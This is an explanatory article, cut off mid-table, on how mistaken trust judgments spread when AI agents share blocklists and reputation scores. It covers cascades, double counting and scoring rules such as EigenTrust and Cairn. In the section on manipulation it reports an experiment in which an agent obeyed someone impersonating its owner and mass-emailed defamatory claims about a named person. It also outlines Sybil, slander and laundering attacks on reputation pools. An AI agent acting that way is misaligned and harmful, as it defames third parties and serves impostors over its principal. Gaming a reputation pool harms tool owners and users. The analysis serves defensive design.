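# Error propagation when AI agents share blocklists and reputation signals

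## What is shared when agents pool judgments about trust

Error propagation in shared trust signals occurs when one AI agent's wrong judgment about a tool, a data source or another agent spreads to other agents and changes what they do. Agents may share the judgment as a blocklist entry, a lowered reputation score or a warning in a data feed. Agents that have never encountered the tool then refuse it or, if the judgment was wrongly favourable, use it when they should not. Some of these errors are accidental, but others come from someone trying to exclude a competitor or get a malicious tool accepted.

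### Agents, tools and principals

A language-model agent is a large language model running inside a loop. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it a task, carries out the actions it selects and returns the results. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop as the defining feature of an agent, which plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts, such as a travel agency that runs a booking agent.

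Tools are functions that an agent can call to read data, analyse it, or change something outside itself, such as a file or a bank balance. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more such tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% of use, measured by downloads. A bad tool can therefore do more damage than it could two years ago, and so can wrongly refusing a good one.

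### Why agents pool judgments

A single agent will try only a small fraction of the available MCP servers. The MCP registry held 23,569 server records in August 2026 (Mehan, 2026, *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*). *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned. An abandoned server isn't necessarily malicious, but the two can look alike to an agent calling them.

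An agent that learned only from its own experience would discover that a tool was malicious only after being harmed by it. A warning from another agent can prevent that harm. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that no agent can establish on its own what is trustworthy in a shared environment, because that takes many independent observers. They built Cairn, a shared rating service, on this premise. They also point out the limits of older safeguards. Code signing checks an artifact when its maker publishes it, and certificates establish who operates a service, but neither shows how well the service works today.

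There is a good case for pooling judgments about trust, and it also explains why errors matter. Reid and colleagues list shared tool registries and reputation systems among the channels that can carry malicious or mistaken content between agents with no direct contact. If an agent wrongly avoids a tool and keeps that judgment to itself, only that agent is affected, but if the judgment enters the pool, most of the tool's users may stop using it.

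### Four forms of shared judgment

A blocklist is a shared list of entities (addresses, domains, accounts, tools, agents) that its users refuse or restrict. A query returns yes or no. The longest-running examples are lists of internet addresses that send spam, which mail servers query through the domain name system. Lewis and Sergeant (2012), in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices*, date the first public one to 1997 and report more than 700 in operation by 2012.

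A reputation score is a number that summarises many reports about how an entity has behaved. *An Architecture for Reputation Reporting* (Borenstein and Kucherawy, 2013) defines reputation as "predictions or expectations" about an entity, so the score is a forecast drawn from past reports. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries in which agents submit and retrieve feedback on other agents. It has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026). A score alone does not show how much evidence it is based on. A middling value can come from a thousand mixed reports or from none, so Chard and colleagues require that an unrated entity look different from an average one.

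A threat feed is a regularly updated stream of indicators said to be malicious, such as domains or the digital fingerprints of files. Machines do most of the reading. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, reports that his security firm sends several thousand indicators a week to an industry alliance and receives indicators from other members. At that volume, a person cannot examine each indicator closely before it takes effect.

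A revocation notice withdraws an approval that its issuer gave earlier. For example, an authority that issued a web certificate vouching for a site's cryptographic key can announce, before the certificate expires, that browsers should stop accepting it. Only the issuer can send this notice, so there are no other reporters to outvote, but the reader has to check for it. If the check fails, the reader must either allow the connection anyway (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

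In practice these forms turn into one another. An agent that refuses every tool scoring below 0.4 has turned reputation scores into a blocklist, and a firewall that loads a threat feed does much the same with the feed's entries.

### The life of a signal

In a hypothetical case, a small company runs a harmless server that converts currencies. A travel agency's booking agent sends it an unusually long batch of hotel prices. The conversion takes twenty seconds, but the agent's harness stops waiting after fifteen. The agent then reports the server to a shared pool as malicious.

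The timeout, at least, is realistic. In *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) surveyed 55 developers of such servers, and 44% had encountered faults of this type. One documented case came from a fixed 15-second limit that was too short for the work. The percentage is rough because fewer than one in twenty invited developers took part, but it is enough to show that timeouts are ordinary.

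At the observation step, the agent knows only that no answer came within fifteen seconds. The error enters when it infers a cause. Mehan provoked 21 failures on ten MCP servers and checked what the replies revealed. The machine-readable fields marked 18 of the 21 as failures but never identified a specific cause. The accompanying text gave a cause in 19, so an agent that wants to know why a call failed usually has to interpret prose written by the server it is judging. Mehan did not test timeouts, which are probably harder to diagnose because a client that stops waiting has no completed reply to interpret.

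The report step turns "no reply after fifteen seconds" into "malicious" and drops details that would let a reader discount the claim, such as the size of the batch, the length of the time limit, and whether the agent tried again. The report can also name the wrong thing, such as the whole server when only one of its tools was slow, or a domain that the server shares with unrelated services. Increasingly, these reports are filed without human involvement. Chard and colleagues wrote an add-on for a coding agent that passes each tool call, with an excerpt of its result, to a small model that grades it and files the rating automatically. A pool needs reporting to take this little effort if it is to cover tens of thousands of tools, but it means that nobody checks the server before the accusation goes out.

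In the next step, aggregation, the pool's operator or a formula combines the reports. One danger is giving a single report too much weight. A less obvious one is miscounting. Suppose the travel agency runs forty copies of its booking agent, all with the same fifteen-second limit, and all forty time out. The pool receives forty complaints. They count as corroboration, which means support for a report from a source that did not learn of it from the first reporter, because each copy timed out for itself. But they add almost nothing, because the copies share the setting that caused the trouble. Mistakes that several judges make together because they have data, methods or an underlying model in common are called correlated errors. Reid and colleagues list a shared model as a separate risk factor.

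During distribution, the entry reaches its readers, some of whom republish it. Entries tend to lose their provenance at this stage, the record of who first observed something, on what evidence, and who passed the report on. Without that record, a second list that merely copied the first looks like independent evidence against the currency server. Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to keep an audit trail for every listing and preferably to publish it.

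An entry has no effect on the server until someone enforces it. Lewis and Sergeant stress that a list without users blocks nothing, and that whoever adopts one takes responsibility for the consequences. They also note that a user can treat a listing as one factor among several in a score. The error at this step is to act on an entry more strictly than its evidence allows. An agent about to send money through an unfamiliar server might sensibly refuse because of one unexplained complaint, but an agent that wants a rough exchange rate risks much less, so the two should not apply the same rule. Agents that no longer call the server also produce no new evidence about it, unless some of them practise retesting, which means using or probing a listed entity now and then to find wrong listings.

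Delisting, the last step, often depends on the injured party noticing that it has been listed. The currency company may see only that its traffic has fallen. Lewis and Sergeant recommend that listings expire automatically unless the reasons for them persist, and that operators answer removal requests within two days, or seven at most. In their experience, some automated lists become less accurate as more time passes since the last detection. Even a prompt removal corrects only the original entry. Copies elsewhere stay in force until their holders receive and act on a retraction, a notice that the earlier judgment was wrong. Delisting can also cause errors when an entry for a harmful server expires too soon.

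### False positives and false negatives

The currency server is a false positive, a harmless entity marked as harmful. A false negative is a harmful entity that goes unmarked. The false positive rate is the share of harmless entities that get marked, which can differ greatly from the share of listings that are wrong. Suppose 100 of the 23,569 servers in the MCP registry are malicious, and a blocklist catches 90 of them with a false positive rate of 1%. The list would also include about 235 of the 23,469 harmless servers, so about 72% of its entries would be wrong. The numbers other than the registry's size are made up, but the effect appears whenever harmful entities are rare.

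The two errors also hurt different people. A false negative harms the principal of any agent that then uses the bad tool. A false positive mainly harms the tool's owner, who may have no say in how the pool works, and users who unknowingly lose a good service. Operators therefore have some reason to prefer over-listing. Some email lists did this openly, listing a whole range of addresses on evidence about a few. Lewis and Sergeant accept the practice, which critics called "collateral damage", if the operator discloses it.

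### Honest error and manipulation

The booking agent's report was an honest error, but a rival currency service could have deliberately filed the same entry, and other agents couldn't tell the difference from the entry alone. Slander is the deliberate filing of false, unfavourable reports about an honest entity. If other agents act on those reports, the result is a false positive. In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many independent participants to make its reports appear corroborated. Reputation laundering means mixing honest reports with false ones to stay credible as a reporter. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) analysed one simple scoring rule under which a reporter could stay in good standing indefinitely by filing one valid report for every two false ones.

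There is reason to expect such behaviour when agents serve different principals. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, defines multi-agent systems broadly enough to include agents with competing objectives, and a shared pool open to anyone fits that definition. List operators have motives too. Lewis and Sergeant mention "spite listings", entries for people whose offence was insulting the operator.

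A single false report can also involve both error and malice. In an experiment described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person impersonated an agent's owner, told it about a made-up emergency that included defamatory claims about a named person, and instructed it to spread the word. The agent emailed its full mailing list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social platform for agents. The lie was deliberate, but the recipients got it from an agent that had not made it up, so a reporter's clean record does not guarantee that its reports are free of other people's lies.

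Shared feedback can also contain false praise. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004 feedback on three blockchains by grouping reviewers whose accounts got their first funds from the same source. According to figures in *AgentValve*, this kind of analysis flags between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as possible members of coordinated campaigns. On two of the chains, discarding their feedback leaves more than three quarters of the rated agents with none. A common funder is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since one company might legitimately pay for many agents.

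Adding reporters tends to cancel out honest errors that have unrelated causes, but it is a less reliable remedy for deliberately false reports because an attacker can add reporters too.

### Why older lists serve as evidence

Direct evidence about agents is limited and recent. The ERC-8004 registries went live in January 2026, and most of the experiments on agents that file or receive trust reports date from the same year. Institutions are newer still. In August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced SAFE, an exchange for confidential reports of AI security incidents, as a draft open for comment. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely set out to make their agents coordinate.

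Email blocklists, threat feeds, certificate revocation and the block lists of online communities are much older than sharing among agents, and researchers have had time to measure them. In these systems too, one party makes a judgment, others enforce it automatically, and the entity judged may learn of it late. The comparison is weaker for how entries are created and acted on. A mail server applies a fixed rule to a list that an administrator chose, whereas an agent may read the free-text reasons attached to a score, respond to them in ways its principal did not foresee, and then add its own report to the same pool. Data from the older systems can show how long wrong entries last and how far they spread, but experiments on agents are needed to measure how often agents create such entries and how readily they act on them.

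## The theory of how a single mistaken judgment spreads

Pooling judgments can correct a mistake or pass it on to everyone, depending largely on whether the judgments are independent. Suppose, for example, that 1% of tools are malicious. A checker (any agent or program that examines a tool and flags or clears it) catches 90% of the malicious tools and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

### One checker, then ten

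Among 10,000 tools, 100 are malicious, and the checker flags 90 of those. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged tool is malicious is therefore 90/189, or about 48%.

Suppose ten checkers of this quality examine every tool and pool their results, and one flag is enough to block a tool. A harmless tool then stays available only if all ten clear it. If the checkers err independently, the chance of that is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 9.6%. The pool catches practically all of the 100 malicious tools, but it also blocks about 947 harmless ones.

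Suppose instead that the pool blocks a tool only after two flags. The false positive rate is then the chance that at least two of the ten checkers are wrong about the same harmless tool:

$$1 - 0.99^{10} - 10 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{9} \approx 0.004$$

At about 0.4%, the pool blocks roughly 42 harmless tools and still catches nearly all the malicious ones, which is much better than any one checker could do.

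The improvement vanishes if nine of the checkers copy the first. Whenever the first wrongly flags a tool, all ten flag it, so the two-flag rule gives a false positive rate of 1% again. The pool also goes back to missing 10% of malicious tools.

Checkers in real pools probably share some of their errors, since language models may make the same mistakes and security vendors may copy each other's verdicts. Suppose half of each checker's false flags come from a fault that all ten share, such as the same short time limit. The two-flag rule then gives a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. Requiring more flags barely helps, because the shared fault makes all ten checkers flag together. Even requiring all ten to flag can't bring the rate below 0.5%.

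### The same result in odds

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence is lost when agents copy a flag instead of checking the tool independently. Before any check, the odds that a tool is malicious are 1 to 99. A flag is 90 times as likely for a malicious tool as for a harmless one (0.90/0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 90, to about 0.9 to 1. Three independent flags multiply the odds by 90 three times, to about 7,400 to 1.

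If an agent sees three flags and two are copies of the first, the odds that the tool is malicious stay at 0.9 to 1. The copies add no information because they follow the first flag whether or not the tool is malicious. An agent that treats all three as independent reports overstates the odds by a factor of 8,100.

Clean results matter too, but blocklists usually leave them out. Each clean check multiplies the odds of malice by about 0.1 (0.10/0.99). The odds of 7,400 to 1 apply if only three checkers looked. If ten looked independently and seven found nothing, the odds are below 1 to 1,000, and the tool is almost certainly harmless. At least five of the ten would have to flag the tool before it was more likely malicious than harmless. An agent that sees "three reports" on a list therefore needs to know how many other agents tried the tool without trouble.

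### Information cascades

Agents can end up copying each other even when each one reasons soundly. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed this independently. An information cascade begins when an agent's best choice, given what others have done, no longer depends on its own evidence.

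Suppose agents come across an unfamiliar tool one after another. Each agent runs its own check and sees whether earlier agents used or refused the tool, but not what their checks found. It refuses the tool if it estimates the probability of malice at above 5%.

The first agent has only its own check result. If the check flags the tool, the probability that the tool is malicious is 48%, so the agent refuses to use it. If the check is clean, the probability is about 0.1%, so the agent uses the tool.

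If the first agent refused, the second can infer that the first agent's check produced a flag, so it starts from a probability of 48%. A clean result from its own check lowers that to about 8%, which is still above 5%, so the second agent refuses, as it would have done after a flag. Its refusal gives the third agent no new information. The third also starts from 48% and refuses whatever its check finds, and so does every agent after it. Any number of later clean checks would leave this unchanged, because the agents don't see each other's results.

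A cascade can also lead agents to use the tool. If the first two agents use it, the third infers that both of their checks came back clean. If its own check then flags the tool, the probability that the tool is malicious rises to only 0.9%, so the third agent uses it anyway, and every later agent does the same.

A harmless tool has about a 1% chance of being permanently refused, nearly always because the first check is wrong. A malicious tool has about a 1% chance of being permanently accepted, mostly because the first two checks miss it. An agent on its own would miss 10% of malicious tools, so watching others helps agents catch them. Sharing leaves the false positive rate unchanged but concentrates the errors, so that about 1% of harmless tools lose all their users instead of each harmless tool losing about 1% of its users.

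Cascades are wrong more often when the evidence is noisier. In the standard example of Bikhchandani and colleagues, good and bad options are equally common, each person's private signal is right with probability *p*, and a person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. If people are grouped in pairs in the order they decide, both people in the first pair choose correctly with probability *p*(1+*p*)/2 and both choose wrongly with probability (1−*p*)(2−*p*)/2. Otherwise their choices cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The first pair to agree starts a cascade. With signals that are right 70% of the time, the cascade is wrong about 25% of the time. Someone who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so seeing others' choices improves accuracy only slightly.

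Banerjee illustrates the waste of information with two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Of 100 people, 99 have private signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, which leaves the original odds slightly in A's favour, so the second person also picks A, and all 100 people end up there.

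These results depend on several assumptions, and each one suggests a remedy. The most important is that agents see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. If the check results were public in the tool example, the third agent would put the chance that the tool is bad at 8% after a false flag followed by a clean check. A clean check of its own would bring that below 1%, so it would use the tool. A pool that publishes findings along with verdicts therefore recovers from most single errors quickly.

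Cascades also require coarse choices. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains that cascades don't form when actions respond to even small differences in private evidence. An agent that could set a spending limit in proportion to its trust would reveal something about its own check each time, much more than if it could only allow or block.

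Timing also matters because the agents decide one at a time. Banerjee showed that people might agree in advance to keep the first few from seeing anyone else's choice, since their independent decisions would inform everyone who decides later. The models also assume that agents have evidence of similar quality. When they don't, a much better-informed agent that decides late can break a cascade, but a slightly better-informed agent that decides first can start one immediately. If a respected security firm is the first to list a tool, others may defer to it even when their combined evidence would be better than the firm's.

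A cascade can break easily because little evidence supports it. In the tool example, one published clean result is enough to let the next agent's own check affect its decision again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public signals in a line of 1,000 people with 75% accurate private signals. The chance of ending in the correct cascade rose from 81% with no public signals to 86% with an average of one, and to 98% with ten.

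It is harder to establish how often real refusals are cascades. The 2021 survey cites a case in which kidney patients turned down good transplants because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused. Tool users have an advantage over those patients because many agents can try the same tool.

### Repeated reports in networks

A cascade requires agents that reason correctly about what others know. Agents that reason less well can spread errors by counting the same report more than once. Suppose one agent wrongly flags a tool, and two others pass the warning on. A fourth agent hears from all three and treats the messages as separate evidence. It puts the odds that the tool is bad at 7,400 to 1, when the single original report supports odds of only 0.9 to 1.

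In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call the failure to allow for repeated information "persuasion bias". They showed that it gives well-connected people more influence than their accuracy justifies. The usual model is repeated averaging, in which each agent keeps replacing its score with the average of its own and its neighbours' scores.

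In a network of ten agents, one central agent exchanges scores with the other nine, which exchange scores only with it. After enough rounds, all ten hold the same score. The central agent's initial score contributes 10/28 of the final weight, or 36%, and each of the others contributes 7%. If the central agent wrongly scored a tool as malicious (1) and the rest scored it as harmless (0), all ten converge on 0.36. With a blocking threshold of 0.3, they all block the tool, even though nine of them initially scored it as harmless.

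Averaging can still be useful. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) had learning agents average their opinions of one another with those of their neighbours, and found that how far the opinions travelled affected how much the agents cooperated. They also acknowledge that averaging may lead the agents to agree on an inaccurate assessment.

People don't always double count. In *Treasure Hunt*, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) gave 789 students hints about three puzzle questions and let them talk for four days. The hints were right 55% of the time and the final answers 61.3% of the time. The answers fitted a model in which students passed on the name of the source along with the hint, and estimated double counting was close to zero. Laboratory experiments in which participants could exchange only guesses did find evidence of double counting. The field result supports attaching provenance to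 trust reports, although the hints travelled only two steps. The researchers suspect that double counting gets worse when people hear many reports from distant parts of a network, as is normal in an automated feed.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how one false statement spreads among language-model agents that reuse each other's messages. In each round, an agent adopts the statement from an affected neighbour with probability β, and an affected agent drops it with probability δ. When few agents hold the statement, it spreads if

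$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Here *A* is a table of who reads whom, and its spectral radius, ρ(*A*), measures how strongly the network can amplify a message. In a group of ten where everyone reads everyone else, ρ(*A*) equals 9.

For a decentralised network, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. If those values held in the group of ten, the left side would be 3.3. δ can't exceed 1, so correction alone couldn't stop the early spread. Agents that dropped the claim would pick it up again from their neighbours unless they also became less willing to adopt it. The estimates come from agents collaborating on tasks, who are meant to reuse each other's work, so agents reading a reputation feed might behave quite differently. The model also treats every relayed message as an independent chance to persuade, so it describes agents that don't check for copies.

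### Judging agents by whom they deal with

A mistaken judgment about one target can also lead to mistaken judgments about others. For example, a pool might lower an agent's reputation for calling a wrongly blocklisted tool, or for refusing to work with an agent whose good reputation is undeserved. Researchers have studied this kind of judgment in work on indirect reciprocity, in which those who help others earn a good reputation and are then more likely to receive help.

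In the basic model, a donor decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to help a recipient, and observers then judge the donor good or bad. Under all four of the best-known rules for judging donors, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. The rules differ in how they treat donors who meet bad recipients, as the table shows. Its last two columns give the long-run share of opinions that are favourable, calculated from the equations in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024). The calculation assumes that observers misjudge 1% of the time and that all donors help exactly those they consider good, so no one is trying to exploit anyone.

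| Rule | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Favourable, one shared opinion | Favourable, independent private opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | good | good | 99% | 91% |
| Stern judging | bad | good | 99% | 50% |
| Image scoring | good | bad | 50% | 50% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 50% | 1% |

Stern judging collapses because a disagreement about one agent leads to a disagreement about another. Suppose two observers disagree about a recipient, and a donor refuses to help it. The observer who thinks the recipient is bad approves of the donor, and the other disapproves. If the donor had helped, their verdicts would have been reversed, but they would still have disagreed.

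The 50% follows from a short equation. Let *h* be the share of favourable opinions. Under stern judging, an observer who makes no mistake approves of a donor whenever the two have the same opinion of the recipient. With independent opinions and a 1% error rate,

$$h = 0.99\,[h^2 + (1-h)^2] + 0.01\,[2h(1-h)]$$

The solutions are 0.5 and about 1.01, but a share can't exceed 1, so only 0.5 is possible. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013) proved that this happens with any amount of private error, or whenever some observers miss some interactions. In the paper's simulation of 100 individuals, everyone began with a good reputation, 99% of the population saw each interaction, and observers erred 1% of the time. After 5,000 interactions, the opinions were in complete disorder.

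Shunning is worse because it labels a donor bad for any contact with a bad recipient, even a refusal to help, so bad labels keep producing more bad labels. Image scoring has a related flaw, since it penalises an agent for refusing someone whom the observer would also have refused. Uchida and Sasaki note that if the only mistakes are failures to help, the bad labels spread until everyone has one.

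Private disagreement also weakens the incentive to cooperate. Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative rule of this kind is evolutionarily stable when opinions are statistically independent. If a donor's opinion of a recipient doesn't predict what observers think of that recipient, the donor gains nothing by acting on it, and does at least as well by helping everyone or no one. In earlier simulations, reported in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) found that most of the eight rules that had looked most successful stopped being stable once observers made errors of perception.

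Gossip can repair this by making opinions agree. In one model that Murase and Hilbe analyse, two randomly chosen individuals talk about a third, and one adopts the other's opinion. After enough of these exchanges, everyone agrees, and the favourable results for shared opinions hold again. Gossip is less effective when it stays within separate groups. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) found that dividing a population into more groups quickly lowers average reputations under shunning and stern judging, to levels that can destabilise cooperation, while simple standing remains effective with any number of groups.

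However, gossip can bring agents into agreement without making them more accurate. If one agent in 100 wrongly believes that a tool is malicious and agents keep copying each other at random, the mistake dies out 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, all 100 come to share it. Gossip therefore leaves the average error rate unchanged, as the cascade did for false positives. Agreement may be most of what a group needs to cooperate, but it doesn't affect whether a tool is malicious.

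Language models don't all apply the same rule when they judge people. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 43,200 short scenarios. Nearly all the models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about how to judge someone who helps or refuses a bad recipient. Most mixed image scoring with simple standing, and two leaned towards shunning. Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. In simulations, its rule produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same view of each person's reputation, and almost none when opinions were private. The scenarios were about people and the models are now old, but the comparison suggests that a rule tested with a central registry could fail badly when agents keep their own records.

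### What the models leave out

Most of these models reduce evidence to two values, such as flag or clear, or good or bad, but real reports vary much more in strength. An agent that caught a tool sending private data to a stranger has strong evidence, while one that waited fifteen seconds for a currency conversion has almost none. If timeouts affect 5% of calls to malicious tools and 4% of calls to harmless ones, a single timeout raises the probability of malice from 1% to only about 1.2%. A pool that records both the data leak and the timeout as "malicious" loses this difference. Finer scales may also help with reputations. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that graded scores can keep cooperation stable where private errors would otherwise undermine it.

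The basic cascade model also leaves out retesting, and its agents never learn how the tool performed for anyone else. Yet with the numbers used here, two independent clean checks would almost exactly cancel one flag, returning the tool to about its initial 1% probability of malice. The new checks must be able to avoid the original mistake, though. Another agent with the same fifteen-second limit would probably time out again. Retesting also exposes someone to the tool, which is a serious risk if the flag was right.

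Agents could also ask where a report came from, which the averaging models don't allow. Tracing three warnings to one observer would bring the odds back down from 7,400:1 to 0.9:1. To detect a fault that several observers share, such as the booking agents' time limit, an agent would also need to know how each observer made its check. It would need some reason to believe the answer too, since all these calculations assume honest reporters, and a dishonest one can invent both an observation and its source.

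## Reputation scoring rules and their limits in simulation

A pool that takes reports from strangers has to turn those reports into a score without knowing which strangers are lying. Online auctions and file-sharing networks faced this problem in the early 2000s, and new services for agents still use formulas from that time.

### The beta rule

Many later systems adapt a formula from Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*. If a tool has *r* good reports and *s* bad ones, its score is

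$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The score is the probability that the next report will be good, as estimated by someone who started with no idea how reliable the tool was. The score is 0.5 with no reports and 0.8 after seven good reports and one bad one. A report can be partly good and partly bad, and a pool can give more weight to reports about larger transactions.

A forgetting factor reduces the weight of old reports each time a new one arrives. Suppose a tool receives 100 good reports and then turns malicious. Without forgetting, its score doesn't drop below 0.5 until the 101st bad report. With a factor of 0.9, seven bad reports are enough. Seven false reports would also push an honest tool below 0.5, so faster forgetting makes false reports more effective.

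The pool can also discount a report according to the reporter's own reputation. A report from someone with no record counts for nothing, while one from a reporter with five good reports and no bad ones counts as about 0.63 of a report. The reporter's reputation is based on how it treated its trading partners, so the discount relies on honest traders also being honest reporters.

Jøsang and Ismail also assume that reports are independent, that the pool counts each one once, and that nobody can change identity. Even honest reporters can violate the independence assumption, as the forty booking agents did.

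### EigenTrust

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, wanted to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. In their system, each member subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other member and replaces negative results with zero. It then scales the results so that they add up to 1. These numbers form a table *C* of who trusts whom. The system finds everyone's overall trust, *t*, by repeating

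$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T} t^{(k)} + a\,p$$

until the values settle. Here *p* is a list of members whom the designers trust in advance, and *a* is the share of trust that returns to them in each round. A member's opinion therefore carries weight in proportion to how much others trust it.

A network of four members shows why *p* matters. P is pre-trusted, H is honest, and M and N are two identities controlled by one attacker. P trusts only H. H gives 90% of its trust to P and 10% to M, which once sent it a good file. M and N trust only each other. If *a* is zero, trust flows from H to M and never comes back, so the attacker ends up with all of it. If *a* is 0.2, M and N together hold 15%. N's support still helps M, which holds 8.4% with it and would hold only 3.4% without it.

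Replacing negative results with zero means that a complaint can only withdraw the complainer's own support, so slander achieves little. But the system also can't pass on a warning, because it treats a bad experience the same as no experience.

In simulations where 40% of members were malicious and vouched for each other, EigenTrust reduced fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Most of the remaining fake downloads came from honest members who shared bad files by mistake. The method depends on choosing the pre-trusted members well, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that this set must not include anyone from a malicious group.

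### The classic attacks

An attacker can slander an honest competitor or give an accomplice false praise. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they built by praising each other and making honest sales. They combined false praise with another common attack, good behaviour followed by betrayal.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a group of attackers that mixed real files with fakes to earn trust. The group did the most damage when half its files were real, and 28% of all download requests then returned a fake. The attackers needed fewer real uploads when some members served only real files and used the trust they earned to vouch for others that served only fakes. Causing 5,000 fake downloads then took about 400 real uploads, compared with more than 1,000 when every member mixed the two. Giving less weight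 to reports from members who behave badly does not stop this attack, because the members who do the vouching serve only real files.

Some attackers need to cause harm only rarely. A tool with 99 good results and one harmful one has a beta score of 0.98, even if the harmful one emptied an account. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't address an attacker who sends one infected file in every hundred.

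An attacker can also abandon a ruined identity and return under a new name. Under the beta rule, this resets a score that ten bad reports had lowered to 0.08 back to 0.5. EigenTrust starts newcomers at zero, which removes the benefit but makes it hard for honest ones to get started. Its designers therefore reserved 10% of downloads for members with no trust. They also saw that in a Sybil attack, an attacker with thousands of identities could take nearly all of that 10% and crowd out the honest newcomers.

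### Limits that apply to any rule

Better formulas can't remove some of these weaknesses. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, considered participants who know each other only through messages, with no central authority to certify identities. Two identities can then prove they are separate only by doing something together that a single attacker could not, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the checks happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer to create as many identities as it likes.

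Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve this. If a new member needs five vouches, five attackers can admit an unlimited number of fake identities. If members don't coordinate their checks, even one weak attacker can gain 20 identities in a network of 100 honest members by showing a different identity to each group of five. Douceur concluded that a large system without a central authority can't meet the conditions for stopping the attack. His result doesn't apply to a registry that verifies the company behind each agent, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that this usually takes manual or in-person checks, which are costly at scale.

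*Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves a related limit for scoring rules that treat all participants alike. It represents trust as a network of weighted links and lets the attacker add fake participants with any links among them. The attacker can then copy the whole network and give one of its identities the same position in the copy that the most trusted participant has in the original. Such a rule has to give both the same score. Some rules that measure trust outward from a chosen participant escape this result, but someone has to choose that participant. A fixed starting point isn't sufficient either, since EigenTrust has one and M still gained from its fake partner.

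*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses a different problem, which arises when participants can take new names. In its game, many players meet at random, stay for a limited time, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. They can sustain a good deal of cooperation in an equilibrium where newcomers accept poor treatment from players with good reputations. Friedman and Resnick proved that, under these assumptions, no other equilibrium supports significantly more cooperation. If established players treated newcomers well, a cheat could escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. A harmless new tool is therefore treated poorly too, because others can't tell it from a returning cheat.

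Making identities harder to create would ease both problems. Kamvar and colleagues suggested requiring new members to read distorted text in an image, but that does little to stop agents whose models can read images.

### Cairn, a shared score for agents

Cairn, the rating service that Chard and colleagues built, adapts the beta rule to tools, data sources and agents. An agent looks up a tool before using it and rates it afterwards, from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). The agent also weights the rating, normally at 1 if it used the tool and 0.5 if it only inspected it.

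Let *g* and *b* be the amounts of good and bad evidence about a tool. When a rating *x* with weight *w* arrives Δ*t* days after the previous one, Cairn first shrinks the old evidence and then adds the new:

$$g \leftarrow 2^{-\Delta t/3}\,g + wx, \qquad b \leftarrow 2^{-\Delta t/3}\,b + w(1-x)$$

Evidence thus loses half its weight every three days. With *n* = *g* + *b*, Cairn calculates the beta score μ and a confidence level *c*, and uses the confidence to pull the score towards 0.5:

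$$\mu = \frac{g+1}{n+2}, \qquad c = \frac{n}{n+3}, \qquad \text{score} = c\,\mu + (1-c)\,\tfrac{1}{2}$$

The table applies these formulas to a new tool that receives only the worst possible ratings, at full weight.

| Situation | Evidence *n* | Beta score μ | Confidence *c* | Cairn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One worst rating | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.458 |
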